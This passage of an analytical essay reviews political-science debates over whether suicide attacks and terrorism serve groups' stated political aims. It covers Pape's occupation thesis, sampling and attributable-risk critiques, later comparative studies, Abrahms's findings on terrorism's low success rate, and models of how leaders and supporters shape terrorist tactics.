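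The Tamil Tigers, who fought for an independent state in Sri Lanka, carried out 75 of the 188 attacks, more than any other group. They recruited from a mainly Hindu population, and their ideology was partly Marxist-Leninist. Pape uses them to argue against the view that Islamic fundamentalism explains suicide attacks. In a *Los Angeles Times* article, *What triggers the suicide bomber* (2010), he makes a similar point about Lebanon, where 22 of the 32 suicide attackers with a known ideology between 1982 and 1989 were communists or socialists. These cases refute the claim that suicide attackers must be religious, but they don't show whether religious groups are more likely than others to use the tactic.

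The campaigns targeted only states that were democracies by Pape's criteria. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed three of them, Sri Lanka, Turkey and Russia, as only partly free. Pape suggests that attackers expect democratic publics to give in more easily and democratic governments to retaliate with some restraint. Attacks may also be harder to organise or publicise in police states.

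Pape supports this with the case of the Kurds. Iraq treated its Kurds far more brutally than Turkey did, yet Kurdish groups used suicide attacks only against Turkey. The comparison is useful because it includes a place where suicide attacks did not happen. But the Kurds of Iraq and Turkey had different organisations, which may have differed in more than the government they faced.

### The attacks missing from the list

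Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, object that Pape *sampled on the dependent variable*, meaning he studied only cases in which the outcome to be explained occurred. Pape's list shows how often suicide attacks stem from an occupation, but not how often occupations lead to suicide attacks, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to station troops abroad.

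They restate Pape's claim about risk in terms of probabilities. Let S mean that an act of resistance is a suicide attack, and let O mean that the group's motive for the act is to make a state withdraw from its home territory. The *attributable risk* is the difference that O makes to the probability of S:

AR = Pr(S | O) − Pr(S | not O)

An attributable risk of 0.1 would mean that suicide attacks are 10 percentage points more common among acts with this motive than among other acts. Pape's list gives the reverse probability, Pr(O | S), which is the share of suicide attacks that have the motive. Bayes's rule connects the two:

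Pr(S | O) = Pr(O | S) × Pr(S) / Pr(O)

Doing the same for acts without the motive, and subtracting, gives

AR = Pr(S) × [Pr(O | S) − Pr(O)] / (Pr(O) × [1 − Pr(O)])

Pape's article supplies two of the three quantities on the right. It counts 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period, so Pr(S) is 188/4,155, or 4.5 per cent. Ten of the 188 suicide attacks had another aim. The PKK carried out six to win the release of its jailed leader, and Hamas carried out four to avenge the killing of one of its members. Pr(O | S) is therefore 178/188, or 94.7 per cent. But Pr(O) also depends on the motives behind the other 3,967 attacks, which Pape's list does not include.

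Ashworth and colleagues therefore calculated what would follow if the motive was behind none of those other attacks, and if it was behind all of them. The table gives these two extremes and three cases in between.

| Share of the other 3,967 attacks that aimed to end an occupation | Suicide attacks as a share of acts with that aim | Suicide attacks as a share of acts without it | Attributable risk |
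|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.25% | 0.997 |
| 50% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.077 |
| 90% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 0.023 |
| 94.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| All | 4.3% | 100% | −0.957 |

The article prints 0.944 as the upper bound, but its counts give 0.997. The printed figure uses 188/4,155 for Pr(O) instead of 178/4,155. An appendix gives bounds of 0.036 and 379 for the ratio of the two probabilities, but these should be about 0.043 and 398. These errors don't affect the argument. Attributable risk always lies between −1 and 1, so Pape's data exclude almost none of the possible values.

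The middle rows support Pape's claim more than the extreme rows do. The association between occupation and suicide attack is positive unless at least 94.7 per cent of the other attacks also aimed to end an occupation. That seems unlikely, because Pape's examples of other terrorist groups include the Red Brigades in Italy and the FARC in Colombia, which fought their own governments. But this is outside knowledge, and it hardly limits the size of the association. The size matters because a government might reasonably keep its troops in place if they raise the share of suicide attacks by 2 percentage points, but bring them home if they raise it by 50.

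The same calculation for religion gives bounds of about −0.97 and 0.98. Ashworth and colleagues imagine a world where all religious extremists use only suicide attacks but are a small minority of terrorists. A list of suicide attacks from that world would still include many secular attackers, so we can't infer from the Tigers' 75 attacks whether religion raises the risk.

The list does not establish the correlation, let alone causation. Adding the other 3,967 attacks would not be enough, because, as Ashworth and colleagues point out, a list of every terrorist attack still leaves out groups with similar grievances that never took up terrorism.

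### A judgement about motive inside the data

In a footnote, Ashworth and colleagues explain that they class an act as religious based only on the group, but class it under occupation based also on the motivation for that particular act. The PKK saw Turkish forces as occupiers throughout the 1990s, yet its 1999 attacks are not classed under occupation because they had a different immediate aim. The data therefore already include a judgement about goals before anyone analyses them.

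This judgement concerns only a handful of attacks but has a large effect on the bounds. If we classify attacks by territory alone, the ten exceptions by the PKK and Hamas become cases of occupation, as all the other attacks on the list already are. The lower bound on the attributable risk then rises from −0.957 to about 0.045, so the attributable risk can no longer be negative. Pape accepts that Saudi Arabia was not under American occupation "per se", but includes Al Qaeda because expelling American troops was one of its major objectives. If we count only real occupations, Al Qaeda's attacks are no longer cases of occupation, and the lower bound falls back to about −0.96.

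Sampling is less of a problem for Pape's conclusion about goals, since a complete list of suicide attacks is a sensible source for inferring what the organisations behind them want. But Pape learns the goals largely from what the organisations announce, so the 95 per cent figure is mostly a finding about announcements. A group that wanted recruits or revenge, but used a foreign army as its justification, would look the same in the list as a group that wanted the army to leave. In value-learning terms, which neither side of this exchange uses, whoever records the motive fills in part of the reward function by hand.

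The timing of attacks is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's classification of motives. Pape calls the suspension of campaigns the most important sign that their leaders think strategically. In the spring and early summer of 1995, Hamas suspended its attacks to give the Palestine Liberation Organisation time to negotiate an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. In July its leaders decided that Israel was stalling and began a new series of attacks, which they stopped once the withdrawal sped up. "Violence is a means, not a goal," the Hamas leader Mahmud al-Zahar said that October.

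A group that valued the violence for its own sake would have had little reason to wait for the negotiators. Pape argues that irrational attackers would strike at random, or whenever the other side enraged them. Hamas's record is mixed by that test. Pape's table gives "retaliation for Israeli assassination" as the goal of its campaign of early 1996. The terrorism researcher Mahmut Cengiz also reports, in the HSToday column *The Global Trajectory of Suicide Terrorism*, that Hamas stepped up its suicide bombings after the Hebron massacre of 1994. These episodes are ambiguous, because a group may retaliate in anger or to deter the next assassination.

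### A complete universe and a necessary condition

In *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2008) called the accusation of sampling on the dependent variable "simply wrong" and questioned whether sample bias should seriously worry someone who has collected every case of a phenomenon. According to an extract on the political science website Good Authority, Pape conceded that the 2003 article did not try to measure causal effects, but said that the critics had ignored the book *Dying to Win*, which compares cases with and without suicide attacks. Pape also described the cause as occupation or, at least, the terrorists' *perception* that someone is occupying territory they prize, which explicitly makes the attackers' state of mind part of the explanation.

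In a rejoinder the same year, Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues answered that suicide attacks were the wrong population to study, and that they had never doubted that Pape's cases were representative of that population. They illustrated the objection by changing some of the nouns in a paragraph of Pape's. In their version, a medical examiner reports that all 16 people who died in a small city last week had been drinking "beverage X", which is water. If each had tossed a coin to decide whether to drink it, this result would occur less than once in 55,000 trials, so the examiner concludes that the link with death is probably real.

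The mistake is using the coin, which amounts to assuming that only half the population drinks water. Similarly, a perfect match between suicide campaigns and occupations means little until we know how common occupations are, and that number, Pr(O), is again missing.

Pape also claimed that occupation was a *necessary condition* for suicide terrorism. Ashworth and colleagues reply that even if this were true, it would show only that occupation raises the risk, not by how much. For example, leaving the house is a necessary condition for being hit by a bus in the street, but it raises the risk only slightly.

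They also doubt that the condition is necessary. Someone using Pape's method in 1986 would have had a complete list of attacks since 1980, all by Hezbollah except one by an unidentified group, and could have concluded that only Shia extremists carry out suicide attacks. The Tamil Tigers began theirs a year later. Pape himself thinks that groups learn the tactic from one another, which is a reason to expect it to spread to new kinds of groups.

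By 2008 it had apparently done so. In July 2003, attackers killed themselves in an assault on a Shia mosque in Quetta, Pakistan, and on Christmas Day a suicide bomber tried to kill the country's president, Pervez Musharraf. The Global Terrorism Database, a public record of terrorist incidents, listed 48 more suicide attacks in Pakistan over the next few years. Pakistan was not a democracy at the time, and Pape had written that the United States was not occupying it. Pape omits the mosque attack from his data and assigns the Musharraf attack to two campaigns, Al Qaeda's against the United States and the Kashmiri separatists' against India.

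Pape's list of occupations raises further doubts. American troops were stationed in Germany, Japan and South Korea throughout the period, but Ashworth and colleagues found none of these countries on the list. The list includes the American occupation of Iraq but not that of Afghanistan. A definition loose enough to cover the American troops in Saudi Arabia, to whom Al Qaeda objected, should also cover many peaceful places, and each would weaken the link between occupation and suicide attacks.

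The political scientist Peter Henne repeated the sampling objection in a blog post, and one commenter replied that it doesn't apply if Pape was looking for necessary conditions. To test whether A is necessary for B, it makes sense to collect cases of B and check each one for A. The commenter added that occupation, unlike oxygen, is a condition that governments can remove. This is a good answer to the joke about the bus, since it would be extremely useful to know about a necessary condition that we could remove without giving up too much. But the Pakistani cases suggest that occupation isn't necessary, at least if "occupation" means occupation by a foreign democracy. Henne suspected that the defence was an afterthought, because Pape had not used any of the methods designed for testing necessary conditions.

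Pape's claim to have a complete list of suicide attacks is also doubtful. *Dying to Win* extended his list to 315 attacks by the end of 2003 and called it the "first complete universe" of them. *Does Democracy Matter?* (Wade and Reiter, 2007) combined it with Pedahzur's list and counted 443 attacks over the same years, though some of the extra attacks may reflect Pedahzur's wider definition. *An Empirical Study of Suicide Terrorism* (Santifort-Jordan and Sandler, 2013) merged three databases and found 2,448 suicide attacks between 1998 and 2010, only 446 of which appeared in more than one database.

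### Comparisons with places and groups that had no suicide attacks

Several researchers have since collected the kind of data that Ashworth and colleagues asked for. Wade and Reiter looked at every country in every year from 1980 to 2003, a total of 3,633 country-years, about 98 per cent of them without a suicide attack on the country or its interests. When they allowed for population, economic development, earlier attacks and other differences, the type of government generally made no significant difference to the number of attacks. The raw counts alone seem to support Pape, as 241 attacks targeted states that Freedom House rated free, 130 targeted partly free states and only 10 targeted states rated not free, while the target of the other 62 was unclear.

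Adjusting for earlier attacks may hide some of democracy's effect, because if a group attacks a country year after year for being a democracy, the earlier attacks are themselves partly a result of democracy. Still, Asal (2006), as described by Wade and Reiter, also found that democracy had no significant effect on suicide campaigns, although occupation and nationalism made them more likely. *A supply-side view of suicide terrorism* (2008) looked at where the attackers came from and found that terrorists from nondemocracies were significantly more likely to launch suicide attacks.

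Wade and Reiter also examined the 58 democratic occupations in Pape's book. In 56 of them, the "occupied" people were a minority living under their own national government. Seven of the 14 occupations that combined a rebellion with a religious difference between the two sides led to suicide campaigns, compared with two of the other 44. This supports Pape's statement that the book compares cases with and without suicide attacks. The comparison can help show which occupations lead to suicide attacks, but it can't measure the effect of occupation itself because all 58 cases are occupations.

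Wade and Reiter could not tell why Pape thought that Corsicans and Basques in France felt occupied but Bretons, Muslims and Roma did not. They also noted that Pape had classed Al Qaeda's 2002 bombing of a Tunisian synagogue as an attack on America, and that for some recent attacks the coding "seems to follow from the hypotheses". They instead counted the minorities in each country that had a distinct religion and either suffered discrimination or had mobilised politically. This avoids guessing at motives, but it gives a minority that has never thought of itself as occupied the same weight as one in open revolt.

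By this measure, occupation mattered only a little. Going from one such minority to four raised a free country's chance of being a target in a given year from 0.35 to 0.59 per cent. Having a Muslim majority raised a country's chance from 0.37 to about 1.1 per cent. (The article prints 10.7 per cent, but its own statistical estimate implies 1.1.)

Later studies separated foreign armies from national governments. Collard-Wexler, Pischedda and Smith (2014), in *Do Foreign Occupations Cause Suicide Attacks?*, use the term "domestic occupation" for cases in which a group seeks independence or autonomy from its own state. They found that only foreign occupation had a strong and consistent effect on the number of suicide attacks. This supports a narrower form of Pape's thesis, but excludes much of his evidence. The Tamil, Kurdish, Chechen and Kashmiri campaigns all seem to be cases of domestic occupation,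 and they account for 90 of the 178 attacks in Pape's campaigns.

Santifort-Jordan and Sandler also avoided judging motives by using the Polity project, a database of political systems that gives special codes to countries under foreign occupation or in transition between governments. Among countries prone to suicide attacks, those with either code had 196 per cent more attacks than those without. Democracies had 24 per cent fewer, though they were also less likely to escape attack altogether. The study included only the 48 countries that suffered at least one suicide attack during the period, so a milder form of Pape's sampling problem remains. Unstable countries such as Afghanistan and Iraq accounted for 65 per cent of the attacks. Since the measure combines occupation with transition, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from foreign troops and how much from the collapse of a government.

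Choi and Piazza (2017), in *Foreign Military Interventions and Suicide Attacks*, considered three reasons foreign troops might lead to more suicide attacks: the troops might provoke a nationalist backlash, offer more and better targets, or be so strong and well defended that rebels turn to suicide attacks to reach them. In data on 138 countries from 1981 to 2005, Choi and Piazza found that interventions led to more suicide attacks only when they supported the local government and involved larger numbers of ground troops. They concluded that the troops probably have this effect by shifting the balance of power against the rebels and making targets harder to attack. Collard-Wexler and colleagues similarly propose that suicide attacks become worthwhile when targets are well defended but still within reach.

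*Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* tests this idea on records of between 22,000 and 170,000 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2016, including the non-suicide attacks missing from Pape's list. Militants used suicide attacks more often against hard targets than against other targets, and succeeded more often when they did. The pattern held for domestic as well as foreign military targets, so foreign intervention does not explain it. If this is right, occupation and suicide attacks may be linked largely because occupying armies are hard targets.

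In a 2010 study of how suicide bombing spreads, Michael Horowitz compared groups that adopted it with groups that did not. In a comment on Henne's post, he wrote that most terrorist groups felt occupied and never used suicide attacks, and that Pape's result disappeared once the study included them. He concluded, "Occupation predicts resistance to occupation, not suicide bombing." Younger and more flexible groups were more likely to take up the tactic, as were groups with links to religious networks. Pape's more recent work also gives networks a large role. *Introducing the new CPOST dataset on suicide attacks* (Pape, Rivas and Chinchilla, 2021) connects the spread of the tactic with networks that Al Qaeda and the Islamic State built.

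The studies disagree partly because they define "occupation" differently. Those that define it as the presence of foreign armies on the ground tend to find that it is associated with more suicide attacks, at least under some conditions. The association has much less support under Pape's broader definition, which counts a group as occupied if it feels occupied.

### Attacks after the withdrawal from Afghanistan

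Suicide attacks have become much rarer since these studies appeared. *Report on Suicide Attacks in 2017* (Mendelboim and Schweitzer, 2018) counts 348 attacks in 23 countries that year. HSToday reports figures from another research centre, which fall from 306 in 2018 to 104 in 2021 and 55 in 2024. Terrorist attacks of all kinds fell by nearly 22 per cent in 2025, to 2,944, according to ReliefWeb's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026).

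Cengiz attributes the decline in suicide attacks mainly to groups turning to drones, rockets and other explosives that do not require the attacker to die. The decline therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer groups have the goals that once led to suicide attacks.

Afghanistan comes closest to a test of Pape's thesis, because the foreign army left. The Taliban carried out most of the country's suicide attacks before August 2021, when American forces completed their withdrawal and the Taliban took power. After that the number fell sharply. This fits Pape's thesis and counts against the idea that the Taliban fought mainly for the sake of fighting. However, the Taliban also gained a state when the army left. A movement that wanted to rule Afghanistan, and cared about foreign troops only because they were in the way, would also have stopped. The local branch of the Islamic State continued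 its suicide attacks, although there was no longer a foreign army to expel.

In Pakistan, by contrast, suicide attacks rose from 7 in 2021 to 31 in 2023, according to HSToday, most notably by the Pakistani Taliban and by separatists from Balochistan. The separatists fit Pape's broad sense of occupation, but the Pakistani Taliban are harder to fit into it. Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge* (2026) ranks Pakistan as the country most affected by terrorism in 2025, with 1,045 incidents and 1,139 deaths. Northeast Herald's *Suicide bombings and US weapons push Pakistan into its deadliest year* reports that the head of a Pakistani research institute blamed the country's death toll that year on a resurgence of suicide attacks and on militants' access to advanced weapons. On 2 August 2026, a suspected suicide bombing outside a police station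 in the Swat district killed at least 14 people, according to The National's *Suspected suicide bombing kills at least 14 in Pakistan* (2026).

### What complete records would leave open

Ashworth and colleagues call the probability of a suicide attack under occupation "unidentified", in much the same sense as in value learning. But more data would solve their problem. Someone who recorded every act, violent or not, by every group with a grievance could count how often each kind of group used suicide attacks.

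Suppose such a record showed that suicide attacks made up 8 per cent of the acts of groups living under a foreign army and 0.5 per cent of the acts of other groups (these numbers are invented). Groups with different goals could produce this pattern. A group might want the army to leave and use suicide attacks to try to pressure it. It might want revenge, and an occupation gives it more to avenge. It might want recruits, if people under occupation admire suicide attackers more. Or it might want to kill soldiers of any nationality and find the occupiers too well guarded to reach in any other way. More records of the same kind would make the 8 per cent figure more precise but wouldn't favour any of these explanations.

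Changes in a group's circumstances could help an observer tell these goals apart, but only if the observer assumes that the group notices the changes and responds sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of observed behaviour can replace such assumptions.

The two problems also overlap in data collection. To complete the table of bounds, a researcher would have to decide whether the group behind each of the other 3,967 attacks wanted to end an occupation, which would require a theory of what a group's announcements and actions reveal about its goals. Researchers who record only where foreign troops are stationed avoid that judgement, but they learn only how groups behave around foreign troops, and all four of the imagined groups could behave that way.

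## Records of whether terrorism achieves its stated aims

A list of attacks omits their outcomes, which seem to be better evidence of motive. If a group bombs buses for thirty years and never gets what it demands, perhaps it wanted something else.

Whether that follows depends on how well the group chooses its methods. Most of the argument concerns three claims that are hard to reconcile: terrorist organisations want the political goals they announce, they have a good idea of what their attacks will achieve, and the attacks rarely achieve those goals. Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, reasons that rational political actors would have used terrorism less over time if it brought them nothing, but terrorism has increased since the early 1980s, so the groups probably have good reason to expect some success. In 2008, Abrahms accepted that terrorism fails and that terrorists are rational,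 but rejected the claim that they are pursuing their stated political goals. In 2012, Abrahms and Karolina Lula accepted that terrorists want those goals and that terrorism fails to achieve them, but concluded that terrorist leaders misjudge their chances.

The three claims do not strictly contradict one another, because a method that usually fails may still be the best one available. Suppose a group values independence at 100. Terrorism succeeds 7 per cent of the time and brings losses the group values at 3, while peaceful protest succeeds 2 per cent of the time and brings no losses. On average, terrorism is worth 4 to the group and protest is worth 2, so a well-informed group would choose terrorism and fail 93 times in 100. A low success rate is therefore evidence against the strategic model only if the group had a better option.

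### Six of eleven, or three of forty-two

Pape found that six of the eleven suicide campaigns he studied, all of which had ended, coincided with significant policy changes by the target government. American and French troops left Lebanon. Israel withdrew from part of Lebanon and, twice, from parts of Gaza and the West Bank. Sri Lanka's government opened talks with the Tamil Tigers, and Israel released the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison.

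In the 2006 study, Abrahms took 28 organisations from the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and compared their 42 stated objectives with the outcomes. He rated each outcome as a total, partial or limited success or as no success, and counted total and partial successes as achievements. Only three objectives, or 7 per cent, were achieved. Hezbollah expelled foreign peacekeepers from Lebanon and later the Israeli army, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka. Economic sanctions, which most scholars consider a weak instrument, succeeded 34 per cent of the time in the leading study of them. Abrahms's method also favoured the groups, because it credited terrorism with every success even where a peace process may have helped, and ignored any backlash.

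The two studies look less far apart if one applies the same standards to both, using each author's own judgement of what happened.

| Standard of success | Pape's 11 campaigns | Abrahms's 42 objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Fully achieved | 1 (9%) | 2 (5%) |
| Fully or partly achieved | 4 (36%) | 3 (7%) |
| Any progress that the author recorded | 6 (55%) | 7 (17%) |

Pape's and Abrahms's figures hardly differ by the strictest standard of success. Pape's rises faster as the standard loosens, largely because the campaigns he studied were mostly about land, and a government can give up part of a territory. Of Abrahms's 42 objectives, 25 were to transform a country's political system or destroy the country. Aims like these, such as Aum Shinrikyo's plan for a utopian society in Japan, are hard to achieve in part.

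How successful Hamas appears depends heavily on the coding. The group accounts for three of Pape's six successes, two for the Israeli withdrawals and one for Yassin's release. Abrahms codes Hamas as having two objectives, a state in all of historic Palestine and the destruction of Israel, and records a limited success on the first and none on the second. He objects that Pape ignored a 167 per cent increase in Israeli settlers over the same period, and the hundreds of Palestinian militants whom Israel imprisoned or killed.

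This reflects a disagreement about what Hamas wanted. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024) explain in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* that Pape defended the looser standard by arguing that terrorists' political aims are often more mainstream than observers realise. On that view, a partial withdrawal may be most of what a group really hoped for. Abrahms trusted the announced goals because, he argued, groups use terrorism to show governments the harm they will suffer if they refuse a demand. Both had to decide what the goal was before measuring success, so neither success rate can be independent evidence of the goal.

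The results also depend on the date of the count and the choice of objectives. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, which would remove one of Abrahms's three successes. Rose, Murphy and Abrahms (2007) debated the 2004 Madrid train bombings in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*. After the bombings, Spanish voters elected a government that withdrew the country's troops from Iraq. Abrahms's list of 42 objectives does not include a Spanish withdrawal, so the bombings could not have raised the success rate even if they caused it.

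### Attacks on civilians and attacks on soldiers

Abrahms's most important finding is that groups that attacked civilians more often than military and diplomatic targets achieved none of their 28 objectives, while the other groups achieved 3 of their 14. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the 42 objectives, all three would have gone to the other groups only about 3 per cent of the time.

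The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the groups also had different aims. Only eight objectives were territorial, and all three successes are among them. Groups that mainly attacked military targets had five of the eight, and groups that mainly attacked civilians had the other three. If the three successes were distributed among these eight by chance, all three would go to groups that mainly attacked military targets 18 per cent of the time, as in Abrahms's data. Two of the three also belong to Hezbollah. The zero for attacks on civilians leaves out limited successes, and three of the four limited successes went to Al Qaeda, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which mainly attacked civilians.

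Abrahms used the State Department's list to avoid choosing famous victories, but the list excludes groups that had already won and stopped fighting, because every group on it remained active after 2001. One such group is the National Liberation Front, which fought France until Algeria became independent in 1962.

Later studies used larger samples. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006 and found that 4 per cent obtained their demands, though some of the rest were still fighting. In 2012 Abrahms compared 125 violent campaigns and found that those against civilians won significantly fewer concessions than those against military targets, after allowing for the strength of both sides and the nature of the demands. Page Fortna (2015) found that rebel groups in civil wars were less likely to get what they wanted if they used terrorism.

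These comparisons test the strategic model better than a success rate does, because they suggest what a group might have achieved by other means. They are not conclusive, since a group may start attacking civilians because it is already losing, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. But the studies agree, which is hard to explain if attacking civilians is generally a good way to win concessions.

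The record of suicide attacks is more mixed. Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, the only successful groups in Abrahms's 2006 study, both used them, and the suicide bombings that helped drive American and French troops out of Lebanon hit military targets. According to Abrahms, groups that mainly attack military targets also account for all the victories in Pape's sample, but that is true only if one discards Hamas's three, as Abrahms does. This leaves unexplained why groups send people to die in attacks on buses and markets.

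### Seven puzzles for the strategic model

In 2008, Abrahms challenged the strategic model of terrorism. As Abrahms describes it, the model assumes that terrorists have fairly stable and consistent political goals, weigh at least the most obvious ways of pursuing them, and choose terrorism when it promises the best political return. Abrahms listed seven habits of terrorist organisations that seem to contradict these assumptions. The last column of the table gives alternative explanations under which the organisations would still have political goals. Abrahms does not accept most of these explanations.

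| What Abrahms reports | Example | How it could fit a political goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians do not achieve the announced goals | None of the 28 groups in the 2006 study succeeded this way | Leaders overrate their chances or have nothing better to try |
| Terrorism is not a last resort | Italian groups of the 1960s and 1970s used it early, when legal protest was open to them | The group is too small to win votes |
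| Groups reject compromise | The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades met an Israeli offer of Gaza and most of the West Bank in January 2001 with a wave of attacks | They do not trust the other side to keep its word |
| Announced goals keep changing | Action Directe, in France, turned from Israel to nuclear energy to the Catholic Church | Leaders disagree or are looking for allies |
| Most attacks are anonymous | Unknown perpetrators carried out 64 per cent of attacks after 1968 | The group fears retaliation |
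| Groups with the same aims fight each other | The Tamil Tigers wiped out other Tamil groups in the mid-1980s | Each wants to rule the future state |
| Groups carry on for decades without success | The 28 groups had been active since 1978 on average | Results are slow and hard to interpret |

Abrahms concluded that terrorists are rational but mainly want close ties with one another, which would explain why they do not give up when they fail to achieve their political aims.

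The first puzzle relies on the 2006 result, which measures failure only if the groups' announced goals are their real ones, but the fourth and fifth suggest that announced goals are unstable and that most attacks come without a demand. The argument is still consistent if we read it as a proof by contradiction, in which Abrahms supposes that the groups want what they announce, shows that their behaviour would then make no sense, and rejects the supposition. But this proof assumes that the groups' behaviour must make sense. Someone who thinks the groups plan badly or hold a false belief can accept all seven puzzles and still believe that their goals are political.

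Abrahms rules out irrationality mainly on psychiatric grounds, quoting the political scientist Louise Richardson's remark that terrorists' main shared characteristic is their normality. But mentally healthy people often misjudge the odds, follow a leader into a bad plan or stick with a failing project because they have already sacrificed a lot for it. The psychiatric evidence makes it unlikely that the attackers are deranged, but it is little help in judging how well their organisations plan.

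Some of the puzzles are also weaker than others. When an attack's perpetrators are recorded as unknown, they may still have wanted credit, because the database may lack the information and people living nearby may know who was responsible. The link between political freedom and the number of terrorist groups does not show that any particular group had a promising peaceful alternative, since a few dozen revolutionaries in a democracy are free to stand for election but would probably lose.

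Groups that refuse a good offer are harder to explain. Hamas claims all of historic Palestine but also professes to value the West Bank and Gaza. If Hamas cared only about its platform, Abrahms argues, it should accept those two territories in exchange for peace, since part of the land is better than none. Distrust is the obvious explanation, because a group that lays down its weapons can no longer make the government honour the bargain. Refusing may therefore be sensible even for people who would like the terms. If the reason is distrust rather than indifference to the land, the group should become more willing to settle when an outside power credibly guarantees the agreement.

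Fighting between groups with the same aims is also puzzling if they care only about those aims. In the early years of the Algerian war, the National Liberation Front and the National Algerian Movement mostly attacked each other instead of the French. Abrahms rejects the possibility that they were fighting over Algeria's future, quoting the historian Benjamin Stora's remark that the nature of the future society was not at issue. But two groups can agree completely about the nature of the future society and still fight over which of them will govern it.

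Abrahms's own social explanation, that members chiefly want company, also fits some of the evidence poorly. Few groups give up violence to become political parties, even though a party would keep members together with much less risk of prison or death. Abrahms would have to explain why these friendships depend on violence, perhaps by arguing that shared danger creates closer bonds than canvassing does. With such additions, the social explanation becomes nearly as flexible as the strategic model.

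### Looking inside the group

*What Makes Terrorists Tick* (Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues, 2009) collects several replies to Abrahms. Erica Chenoweth, Nicholas Miller and Elizabeth McClellan welcomed his challenge to assumptions that rational-choice scholars take for granted, but thought he had rejected strategic models without enough evidence or qualification. They explain the seven puzzles by looking inside each group, especially at the relationship between its leaders and its constituents.

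An invented case shows how such an explanation could work. The leader of an armed group privately thinks a government's offer is fair. Half the fighters think it is a betrayal and would leave with their weapons if the leader signed. The leader rejects the offer and orders an attack to reassure those fighters. To an outsider, the group seems to refuse compromise by reflex, although the leader, the moderate fighters and the hardliners all have political goals and act sensibly.

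This is a reasonable defence, but a model with enough factions can explain almost anything. An analyst can say the moderates were stronger if a group accepts an offer and the hardliners were stronger if it refuses. The explanation is testable only if someone measures the factions' strength before the decision, for example by counting the fighters who have threatened to leave.

Hillel Frisch and Paul Staniland also replied, and Abrahms answered the critics in the same exchange. Three years later, his position had changed. In their 2012 article, Abrahms and Lula listed his 2008 paper among the works that attribute an apolitical motive to terrorists, called such claims "problematic", and cited Staniland's reply to support the view that aggrieved groups choose their tactics to promote political agendas.

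### False hopes from guerrilla wars

Abrahms and Lula think terrorist leaders want political change but overestimate what attacks on civilians can achieve. The leaders see guerrilla movements defeat stronger enemies and conclude that violence works for the weaker side. They overlook that those movements mostly attacked soldiers.

In support, they point out that waves of terrorism have followed guerrilla victories. The number of terrorist groups rose from 10 to 55 in the decade after 1968, when left-wing radicals in Europe, Japan and the Americas were inspired by the wars that had ended colonial rule. Yet Che Guevara, one of the radicals' heroes, had warned that terrorism was generally ineffective and could turn people against a revolution. In May 2000 the Israeli army left southern Lebanon after years of attacks by Hezbollah, and the second Palestinian uprising began a few months later. Leaders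 of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad cited Lebanon as proof that they could win. Their attacks on Israeli civilians instead moved voters to the right, and Israel reoccupied most of the West Bank.

Abrahms and Lula also went through 98 interviews, letters and religious rulings by Osama bin Laden from 1994 to 2004, noting every campaign by a non-state group that bin Laden used to predict success against the United States. They found 65 references, all to guerrilla campaigns, most often those in Afghanistan, Lebanon and Somalia.

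All 65 fit the theory, but they would probably fit other theories as well. A leader who did not believe in victory but needed recruits would also talk about victories, and if Abrahms is right that attacks on civilians almost never succeed, nearly all the victories he could cite came from guerrilla wars. Abrahms and Lula recognise that the statements might be propaganda, so they included private ones. The private statements are the valuable part of the evidence, although a letter to a subordinate may also be meant to encourage him.

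Bin Laden's reaction to the results is more revealing. He complained that the September 2001 attacks had led the United States to increase its troops in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold, and in the months before his death he told his lieutenants not to target Western civilians. If he had valued the attacks for the comradeship they brought, he would have had less reason to complain about troop numbers or change his orders.

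Abrahms had pointed out a serious difficulty with the false-belief explanation in 2008. A mistaken belief can explain why a group starts a campaign, but a group that keeps failing should eventually notice. Abrahms cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that after a few years of war both sides should have an accurate idea of each other's strength and determination, and quoted the philosopher Loren Lomasky, who wrote that rational agents "are not systematically unable to distinguish efficacious from inefficacious activity".

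In 2012 Abrahms and Lula quoted the same passage from Lomasky for a different purpose. Lomasky had said that social scientists consider terrorists no less rational than anyone else, and Abrahms and Lula replied that everyone else makes this mistake too. Presidents from Truman to George H. W. Bush misapplied the lesson of Munich, that appeasement only encourages an aggressor, and political scientists who argue that terrorism works nearly always cite guerrilla campaigns. These examples make it believable that a group would make the error at first. They do less to explain why it would keep making the error for thirty years, although new guerrilla victories may revive old hopes, and a group that judges its chances by events in other countries may pay too little attention to its own failures.

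In value-learning terms, which neither article uses, the explanation for terrorism's failures moved from the reward function in 2008 to the planner in 2012.

*Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms 2015) offers another explanation, attributing many attacks on civilians to weak leadership. Groups were more likely to attack civilians after drone strikes had killed their leaders, when they were decentralised, and when their operatives were far from headquarters. If this is right, a record of attacks on civilians may reflect leaders' loss of control, and the leaders may neither want such attacks nor believe they work.

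### Terrorism that works for its supporters

Coe and colleagues suggest that researchers have been measuring terrorism's success for the wrong people. In their model, the people who shelter, fund and praise a terrorist organisation use it to put pressure on a government. The organisation can sincerely pursue its announced goal and fail completely, while its supporters get much of what they want.

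The model has three players who disagree about a policy, such as how much self-rule a region should have. The government's preferred level is 0, the supporters' is higher and the organisation's is higher still. In each period the government sets the policy. The supporters then decide how much to help the organisation, and the organisation decides whether to attack. More help makes the organisation more willing to fight and more likely to overthrow the government, though its chance of doing so may be tiny. Attacks hurt everyone, including the supporters.

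Supporters can threaten to pay for one round of attacks if the government withholds a concession they expect, and to stop once it gives way. Supporters in a strong position could make a stronger threat, to fund the organisation until it wins. But that describes a popular rebellion more than terrorism, and the threat makes no sense if the supporters would dislike the organisation's rule even more than the government's.

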